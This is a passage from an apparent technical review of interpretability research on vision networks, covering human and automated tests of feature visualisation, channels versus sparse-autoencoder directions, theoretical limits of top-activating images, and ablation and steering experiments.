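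Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task harder for two of the networks by using new photographs from less extreme parts of the activation range, starting at the 99th percentile. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were optimised images. People can therefore recognise what activates a channel most without being able to predict its more ordinary responses.

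The researchers state that their approach assumes features correspond to individual units. They take people's above-chance accuracy as a sign that this assumption is at least partly right, but acknowledge that the result doesn't rule out features spread over many units.

Human experiments are too expensive to cover whole networks, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participant with a program. It uses DreamSim, a measure of image similarity trained to agree with human judgements. Let q⁺ and q⁻ be the new photographs with strong and weak activation, E⁺ and E⁻ the two sets of reference images, and s(q, E) the average similarity between a photograph and a set. The program computes

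D = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]

and converts D into a probability of choosing correctly. A unit's score is the average probability over 20 trials.

The scores correlated with human accuracy at 0.80 for individual units and 0.98 for network averages. In a further test, the researchers used the program to pick the easiest and hardest units in two networks and showed them to 236 people, who found the same units easy and hard.

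Zimmermann and colleagues later scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. GoogLeNet scored highest, and networks that classified images more accurately tended to score lower. Wider convolutional layers scored higher, which fits the idea that features share channels when a layer has too few channels.

The program can also score learned directions. In one GoogLeNet layer, where channels already averaged 0.912, sparse autoencoders brought no clear improvement. In a ResNet-50 layer where channels averaged 0.854, autoencoder features averaged between 0.892 and 0.922, depending on how sparse they were. Learned directions may therefore help most where the channels are hard to interpret. But the program's agreement with people was tested on the network's own units, not on learned directions. The automated comparison by Klindt and colleagues, which favoured directions from clustering, has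 the same limitation.

### Choosing by elimination

A participant can sometimes find the right photograph without understanding the unit at all. Rearranging the formula for D shows how:

D = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁺)] + [s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻)].

The first bracket depends only on the strongly activating references, and the second only on the weakly activating ones. Suppose the strongly activating images are a jumble, equally similar to both new photographs, so the first bracket is zero. If all the weakly activating images show corn, and one of the new photographs does too, its similarity to them might be 0.6, compared with 0.2 for the other. D is then 0.4, and the program favours the right answer. A person can likewise infer that the unit is not a corn detector and choose the other photograph.

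In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps people by replacing the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the activation ranking. These images carry almost no information about the unit, so accuracy should have fallen to 50 per cent, but it was 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for the vision transformer ViT-B/32.

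In the study of nine networks, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and the transformer 80, but the transformer did better when each is compared with its own baseline. A difference of a few points between two networks, or between two kinds of unit, therefore means little unless elimination helps viewers equally in both cases.

### Channels against learned directions

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, ran the most direct human test of whether learned directions are easier to understand than channels, which they call neurons. The March 2026 version covers three experiments with 481 participants and 16,835 responses. The researchers chose 80 channels in each of two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG16, and found a matching direction for each channel:

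1. Collect the 300 photographs that activate the channel most.
2. Apply non-negative matrix factorisation to the whole layer's activations on those photographs, which gives ten directions.
3. Keep the direction that is most often the strongest of the ten across the 300 photographs.
4. Take the 2,500 photographs that activate the channel most and the 400 that activate it least, and rank these 2,900 by their score on the new direction.

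Each participant saw either channels or learned directions and completed 40 trials. The three experiments had 133, 130 and 129 participants left after checks on attention and practice results.

Experiment I used the standard task on ResNet50. The researchers then noticed that people could solve some trials by sorting the photographs into broad categories. In one trial, the weakly activating images made it obvious that the channel wasn't a monkey detector, but it was hard to say what the strongly activating images had in common.

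For Experiment II, they therefore chose weakly activating images with the same ImageNet labels as the strongly activating ones. When they couldn't find enough, they used broader categories from WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy. If the strongly activating images show terriers, for example, the contrasting images might show other dogs. The participant then has to notice something more specific than the type of animal. Experiment III applied the same control to VGG16.

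| Experiment | Network | Control for categories | Channels | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II | ResNet50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III | VGG16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Learned directions did better in all three experiments, and each difference was statistically significant. Assuming people either recognised the pattern or guessed, the results of Experiment II imply that they recognised it in 52 per cent of trials with channels and 70 per cent with learned directions. The gap was larger with the control than without it, so sorting by category is unlikely to be the main cause. But the researchers looked through the trials and judged that the control had only partly worked. They also didn't measure how well people would do by elimination alone with each kind of unit.

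Accuracy for learned directions rose with depth in both networks, with correlations of 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For channels, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The advantage of learned directions was therefore greatest in later layers, where *Feature Visualization* had found channels harder to interpret.

A clear direction is of little use if it doesn't affect the network's output. Colin and colleagues estimated each unit's importance by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the class score. Learned directions were about as important as their matching channels in ResNet50 and slightly more important in VGG16. This estimate is separate from the viewing task and relies on gradients rather than removing the unit.

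### How the unit changed the ranking of networks

People did about equally well on the two networks with channels (76.2 per cent for ResNet50 and 77.1 for VGG16), but significantly better on ResNet50 with learned directions (85.1 per cent against 81.5). The automated score had put VGG16 slightly ahead on channels. Someone who tested only channels could therefore conclude that ResNet50 had no advantage, or even that it was harder to understand.

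Colin and colleagues think the reason is that ResNet50 spreads its features over more channels. To measure this, they calculated an axis-alignment score for each learned direction d in a layer with p channels:

H(d) = (√p − ‖d‖₁ / ‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1).

Here ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the weights, which are all non-negative, and ‖d‖₂ is the direction's length. With four channels, √p is 2 and the denominator is 1, so the score is 2 − ‖d‖₁ / ‖d‖₂.

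| Direction | Sum of weights | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.59 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0 |

A direction that matches a single channel scores 1, and one that uses all channels equally scores 0. The learned directions averaged 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. The same score means more mixing in a wide layer than in one with four channels. In a layer with 256 channels, a direction that gave equal weight to 100 of them would score 0.40, and one that gave equal weight to about 86 would score 0.45. The learned directions in both networks are therefore far from single channels, and the difference between the networks is modest.

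Colin and colleagues read the lower score as a sign of more superposition in ResNet50, but there are other possible explanations. Suppose one channel responds only to fur and another only to floppy ears. Photographs of dogs activate both, so matrix factorisation may return a direction that combines them, even though neither channel is polysemantic. The score measures only how many channels a direction uses, so it can't be used to determine whether those channels are polysemantic.

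### What the comparison leaves open

The researchers learned each direction from one channel's top 300 photographs and ranked it only on photographs they had selected using that channel. This makes the comparison fair, but it also means the experiments mainly tested whether people understand one part of a channel's strong responses more easily than the whole. If a channel responds to cats and cars, and the chosen direction captures the cats, the direction's images will look more alike than the channel's. The cars remain unexplained unless someone also studies the other nine directions. Colin and colleagues leave directions learned from a whole layer's activations to future work.

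Of the ten directions, the researchers chose the one that most often dominated the 300 photographs. They rejected a random choice because some of the ten might capture only noise, and they rejected choosing by importance because they hadn't chosen the channels that way. Their rule is a reasonable compromise, but it favours common, consistent patterns, so the results don't measure how clear a typical learned direction is.

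Other human comparisons have sampled learned features more broadly, but with simpler ratings. Colin and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Bricken and colleagues compared neurons and learned features in a language model. One of the researchers rated 162 neurons and features, using examples from across each one's activation range, and found the learned features much more interpretable. Including examples beyond the strongest activations is an advantage, but ratings from one person with an interest in the outcome are weak evidence.

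*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a larger comparison in a vision transformer. The researchers and 16 non-experts rated neurons and sparse autoencoder features as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing which was which. Both groups of raters gave the features higher ratings than the neurons in every layer. The autoencoders worked on the residual stream, where no nonlinearity is applied to the individual entries. If the neurons also came from there, they were a weaker baseline than the channels of a convolutional network.

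Ratings also depend on how sure people feel, which can be misleading. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues asked people to describe sparse autoencoder features in six vision transformers, or to click where a feature would respond in a new photograph. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, but they clicked least accurately on these and agreed least about what the features showed.

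These participants saw optimised images of learned directions, but always together with nine photographs and maps of where the feature responded, so we can't tell what the optimised images contributed. The study also didn't compare learned directions with channels or random directions.

No published experiment appears to have had people compare channels, random directions and learned directions using optimised images. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a version of the covering task with individual units and suggests a parallel study with learned directions. The main experiments by Colin and colleagues used photographs instead of optimised images throughout, which matters because a random direction's optimised image may look more mixed than its top photographs. A fair test would also need equally careful regularisation for all three kinds of unit.

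## Whether the picture matches what the unit does

In most of the human experiments, participants had to predict which photographs activate a unit, but people often want to conclude more than that from an optimised image. If the image for a unit shows dog fur, for example, someone might use it to support any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
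| The unit responds to dog fur | Images of dog fur activate the unit strongly |
| The unit responds mainly to dog fur | Across a broad range of images, the unit is active when dog fur is present and quiet otherwise |
| The network uses the unit to detect dog fur | Removing or adding the unit's activity changes the output as if dog fur had disappeared or appeared |

These claims are largely independent. The network may not use a unit that responds only to dog fur, and a unit it needs for recognising terriers may also respond to carpets. An optimised image is direct evidence only that the unit responds to the pattern in that image, and it may do so for different reasons than it responds to photographs.

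### Optimised images and photographs inside the network

If an optimised image explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate the same detectors for paws and whiskers as a photograph of a cat does. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this on InceptionV1, using units in the last layer because each stands for a known class. They picked ten classes at random, made ten optimised images for each, and compared the images with photographs that the network classified correctly.

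For every layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations of two images, which is high if the same cells are strong and the same cells are weak. They put the result on a scale:

score = (r_optimised − r_different) / (r_same − r_different).

Here r_optimised is the average correlation between optimised images and photographs of the same class, r_same is the average between two photographs of the same class, and r_different is the average between photographs of different classes. If these were 0.22, 0.30 and 0.20, the score would be 0.2.

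The score was close to zero in the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Where it was close to zero, an optimised image of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of an aeroplane would be. The low scores extended to layers that respond to parts of objects. Low scores in the early layers alone would matter little, since an optimised image can have unusual colours and textures. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images.

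They also checked whether any unfamiliar image would do as badly as optimised images. They recalculated the two baselines with photographs from ImageNet-V2, which is newer and has the same classes, and from NINCO, which has no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections were still much more alike than optimised images and ImageNet photographs were. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore isn't enough to explain the result, although optimised images may differ from the network's training images much more than anything in NINCO does.

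The test covers only ten classes in one network. It also compares activations cell by cell, so the same feature in a different place counts as a difference. Part of the gap may therefore come from layout. Photographs of one class differ in layout too, but photographers tend to put the subject near the middle, while optimised images of a class often repeat fragments all over. The main test didn't include hidden channels or learned directions, so we can't tell whether their images would do better.

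A high score wouldn't prove that the picture matches what the unit does, either. Geirhos and colleagues describe a unit that detects grass in a network trained on photographs of cows in fields. If its optimised image showed realistic cows on grass, the image would pass the test and still mislead viewers about what the unit detects. They also showed that someone with access to a network can change its optimised images in almost any way they choose while barely affecting how the network processes photographs.

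### What a few extreme images can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also proved limits on what anyone can infer from the images that activate a unit most and least. One of their proofs uses an image with two pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Unit A outputs the brightness of pixel 1, and unit B outputs 1 minus the brightness of pixel 2.

| Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|
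| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both units reach their maximum on the image in the top row and their minimum on the image below it, so the same two pictures can represent either unit. But on an all-white image, one unit is at its maximum and the other at its minimum. Someone who has only the pictures can do no better than guess 0.5 for that image, which is off by half the range for both units.

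The general theorem covers neural networks, including trained ones. Suppose a method predicts a unit's activations from the two images that activate it most and least. For any unit, there is another possible unit with the same two images for which the method's prediction is off by at least half the activation range on some input. Even with both images, we can't be sure whether a new image will bring the unit closer to its maximum or its minimum. The exceptions require very restrictive assumptions, such as already knowing that the unit's activation changes only slowly as the image changes.

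In the proof, a unit is any rule that turns an image into one number, so switching between neurons, channel averages and directions can't remove this limit. But the theorem concerns the worst case, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces such misleading units. People in the experiments by Borowski and colleagues predicted activations better than chance, so the pictures are often informative in practice.

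### What later methods have changed

*VITAL*, which matches the activation statistics of real photographs instead of maximising a unit's activation, reduces some of these failures. One basic check is whether a network recognises an image optimised for one of its own classes. ResNet50 recognised 99.9 per cent of *VITAL*'s images, compared with 21 per cent of those made with the standard method and 29 per cent of those made with magnitude constrained optimisation. CLIP, a separate network, recognised the class in 67 per cent of *VITAL*'s images and 69 per cent of real photographs.

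Results for hidden units were weaker. The researchers compared optimised images for 90 units in ResNet50 with each unit's 50 top-activating photographs. Their score was the probability that an optimised image activates the unit more than a photograph does.

| Method | Probability |
|---|---|
| Standard optimisation | 0.31 |
| Magnitude constrained optimisation | 0.26 |
| *VITAL* | 0.56 |

Images from the two older methods usually activated the unit less than the photographs that activated it most. But Geirhos and colleagues found that in another ResNet-50 layer, optimised images usually gave much higher activations than photographs, so the result probably depends on the layer and the settings.

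*VITAL* also weights activations by how much they contribute to the target unit. This keeps grass out of the picture for a unit that detects animal ears, even if ears and grass often appear together. We expect its images to do better on the test by Geirhos and colleagues, but partly because the method is designed to make activations resemble those of photographs. The theoretical limit remains, because a few images can't determine how a unit responds to all others.

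### Whether a unit responds mainly to what the picture shows

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a channel's effect on a network comes from the images that activate it most. They set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded, for each of 50,000 photographs, how much this changed the network's accuracy and its loss, the error that training minimises. They then added up the sizes of these changes, starting with the photographs that activated the channel most.

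| Photographs counted | Share of the total effect, all layers | Share of the total effect, last block |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Top 1,000 | 10% | 14% |
| Top 5,000 | 31% | 39% |
| Top 25,000 | 77% | 85% |

Each of the top 100 photographs had about eight times the average effect, but together they accounted for very little of the total. The exact shares depend on the method, because setting a channel to zero also removes its normal background activity. A photograph can therefore add to the total even when the channel responds to it no differently than to most others. Replacing the activation with the channel's average would exclude this background contribution.

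What a channel responds to can also vary with how strongly it activates. In the last block, channel 140 responds to birds at all strengths, but the kind of bird varies. Channel 136 responds most strongly to snow, skis and sledges, and more weakly to dog-like animals. A picture of snow would correctly show what activates channel 136 most strongly, but it would be wrong to conclude that the channel responds mainly to snow. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe each channel as a weighted sum of several concepts, fitted to its whole range of activations.

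A channel can also have several favourites at the top of its range. The polysemanticity index of Gupta and Kumar measures this by sorting the 50 image patches that most activate a channel into two to five clusters. They compare each of the index's three parts (clean clusters, agreement with class labels, and distinct descriptions) with 20 randomised versions and convert it as follows:

calibrated score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = (score − average by chance) / spread by chance.

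A part at chance level scores 0.5, so a channel at chance on all three parts has an index of 0.5³, or 0.125. If all three parts are one spread above chance, the index is about 0.39.

Shuffling which patch belongs to which cluster is a sound way to calibrate the agreement with class labels, because it breaks any real connection. The calibration for clean clusters is seriously flawed, because it randomly rotates the vectors that represent the patches, which leaves the clusters exactly as far apart as before. Gupta and Kumar say that the rotation destroys the clusters, but it can't explain the perfect separation from chance that they report for this part in the last block. The channel rankings are also unstable, since the ranking from 40 patches had a correlation of only 0.42 with the original ranking from 50.

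Gupta and Kumar then tested the clusters by editing images for ten high-scoring channels. They replaced the patch that activated a channel most with one of the following:

- **Another patch from the same cluster** raised the activation by 0.15 on average, on a scale based on the channel's typical range.
- **A patch from the channel's other cluster** lowered it.
- **A patch from an unrelated channel** also lowered it.

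This suggests that patches within a cluster can stand in for each other. The researchers also see it as evidence that the clusters are real causes of the activation, but if a channel responds to both cats and cars, a car patch should activate it strongly even in place of a cat. The drop could mean that the surroundings matter, since a piece of a car doesn't fit into a photograph of a cat. Showing that each concept drives the channel separately would require patches from both clusters to activate it more strongly than unrelated patches do, preferably on a neutral background.

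### Removing units

Researchers can test whether a network uses a unit by switching it off. Morcos and colleagues found that units specialised in one class mattered no more to overall accuracy than other units, and suggested that studying such units could mislead. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment on channels, mainly in AlexNet and ResNet18, and also measured accuracy for each class.

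One channel in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. The network has 365 classes, so damage to one or two barely affects the average. Removing a waterfall channel lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

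The largest drop among 365 classes will look impressive partly by chance, so a comparison with other directions is essential. Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations at random, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated back. For a direction v of length 1, this changes an activation vector h to

h − (h · v)v.

In both AlexNet and ResNet18, removing a channel did more damage to its worst-affected class than removing a random direction did, but the difference in overall accuracy was tiny.

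We would expect this if a class depends on a few channels. Suppose only the bed channel is active, at 10, in a layer with 256 channels. A typical random direction has a weight of about 0.06 on that channel, so removing the direction only lowers the channel to 9.96, while removing the channel lowers it to 0. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the network relies on channels more than on random directions. It didn't test learned directions, which might matter more than channels.

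Training also affects how concentrated a network's knowledge is. Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with dropout, randomly switching off half the channels in its last convolutional layer, which spread information about each class across the layer. Removing any one channel then did much less damage, and fewer channels matched a labelled concept. A picture of a single channel would reveal less about how such a network recognises anything.

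Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed groups of channels from the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 that classifies scenes. They then tested how well the network could tell one class from all the others, a task on which guessing is right 50 per cent of the time. For "ski resort", the four most important of the 512 channels responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

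| Channels removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% |

Removing the 20 most important channels lowered accuracy across all classes only slightly, from 53.3 to 52.6 per cent. Results for the other scenes were similar. On average, removing a class's top 20 channels reduced its accuracy to 53.0 per cent, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. The researchers ranked the channels on training images and measured the loss of accuracy on new ones, so a lucky choice of channels can't explain the result.

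These experiments show that the network depends on the channels, and what the channels respond to makes sense for the class. But they don't prove that the network uses the snow channel because it detects snow. The channel might also respond to something else that ski resorts have in common, and removing the channel would do the same damage if the network relied on that feature instead.

### Adding activity and watching what appears

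We can see a unit's effect more directly in a network that generates images, because the output is a picture. Bau and colleagues studied a generator trained on photographs of churches. Switching off the 20 channels that best matched trees removed 53 per cent of the tree pixels, and the generator filled in walls and windows where the trees had been. Switching on 20 door channels added doors to buildings in suitable places and styles, but almost never in trees or the sky. These results support the claim that the network uses the channels to draw trees and doors. But setting 20 channels together amounts to moving along a direction, so the results are weaker evidence of what each channel does alone.

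Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, applied a similar idea to vision-language models, which connect an image network to a language model. They trained sparse autoencoders on the image networks of Gemma 3 and InternVL3, and then described each learned direction in four steps:

1. Give the model a blank white image.
2. Add the direction, multiplied by a fixed strength, to the activation vector at every position of one layer.
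3. Let the later layers run as usual.
4. Ask the language model what it sees.

For comparison, the same language models described each direction from its five top-activating photographs, with the active areas highlighted. In a third method, the researchers showed the models these photographs and added the direction at the same time. To score a description, they had an image generator draw it and calculated the probability that the drawing activated the direction more than a random photograph did.

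| Basis of the description | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Added direction, blank image | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Top-activating photographs | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Both together | 0.838 | 0.833 |

Adding random vectors gave much worse descriptions, so the blank-image method picks up something specific to each direction. Descriptions from photographs scored better than those from the blank-image method. But the score measures what activates a direction, while the blank-image method shows how that direction affects the rest of the model, so a description could be right about the effect and still score badly.

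The photographs also led to some wrong descriptions. Ferrando and colleagues looked at the 300 directions where the two methods differed most in how well their descriptions matched the active area. For 125 of these in each model, the photographs led to a description of an animal, although the direction seemed to represent the background. For example, the model described a bird on a branch when the direction responded to the branches. When the researchers hid everything outside the active area, the number fell to 23 for Gemma 3 and 19 for InternVL3, so most of these mistakes came from the surroundings shown in the photographs.

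### Whether a different unit helps

Choosing a better direction could help most with the claim that a unit responds mainly to one thing. Separate directions for snow and dogs might each be simpler to describe than channel 136. A better direction wouldn't make an optimised image more like a photograph, and researchers would still need to test its effect on the network. Neurons did as well as learned directions in the circuits that Arora and colleagues studied, so a learned direction isn't necessarily closer to what a network uses.

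Directions trained on labelled examples have a further problem, because a classifier can learn what usually accompanies a concept instead of the concept itself. *Probing the Probes* demonstrates this in ResNet50. For a concept such as "horse", the researchers trained one classifier on images with and without horses, then trained a second to pick out the images without horses that the first had wrongly labelled as horses. The second classifier's training images contained no horses, yet it could separate images with horses from images without them.

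Across 148 concepts, classifiers trained only on mistakes averaged 74 per cent accuracy, compared with 81 per cent for normal classifiers. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. The directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear together, had a similarity of only 0.44. Much of a normal horse direction may therefore represent things that tend to appear near horses.

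Someone who has trained an accurate horse classifier may see no reason to suspect this problem. Feature visualisation can help reveal it. The researchers used it to check what their directions had picked up, and they also measured whether each direction was active on the labelled object or on its surroundings. Directions generally matched their concepts better when the training method took account of where the object was and didn't depend on its position in the image.
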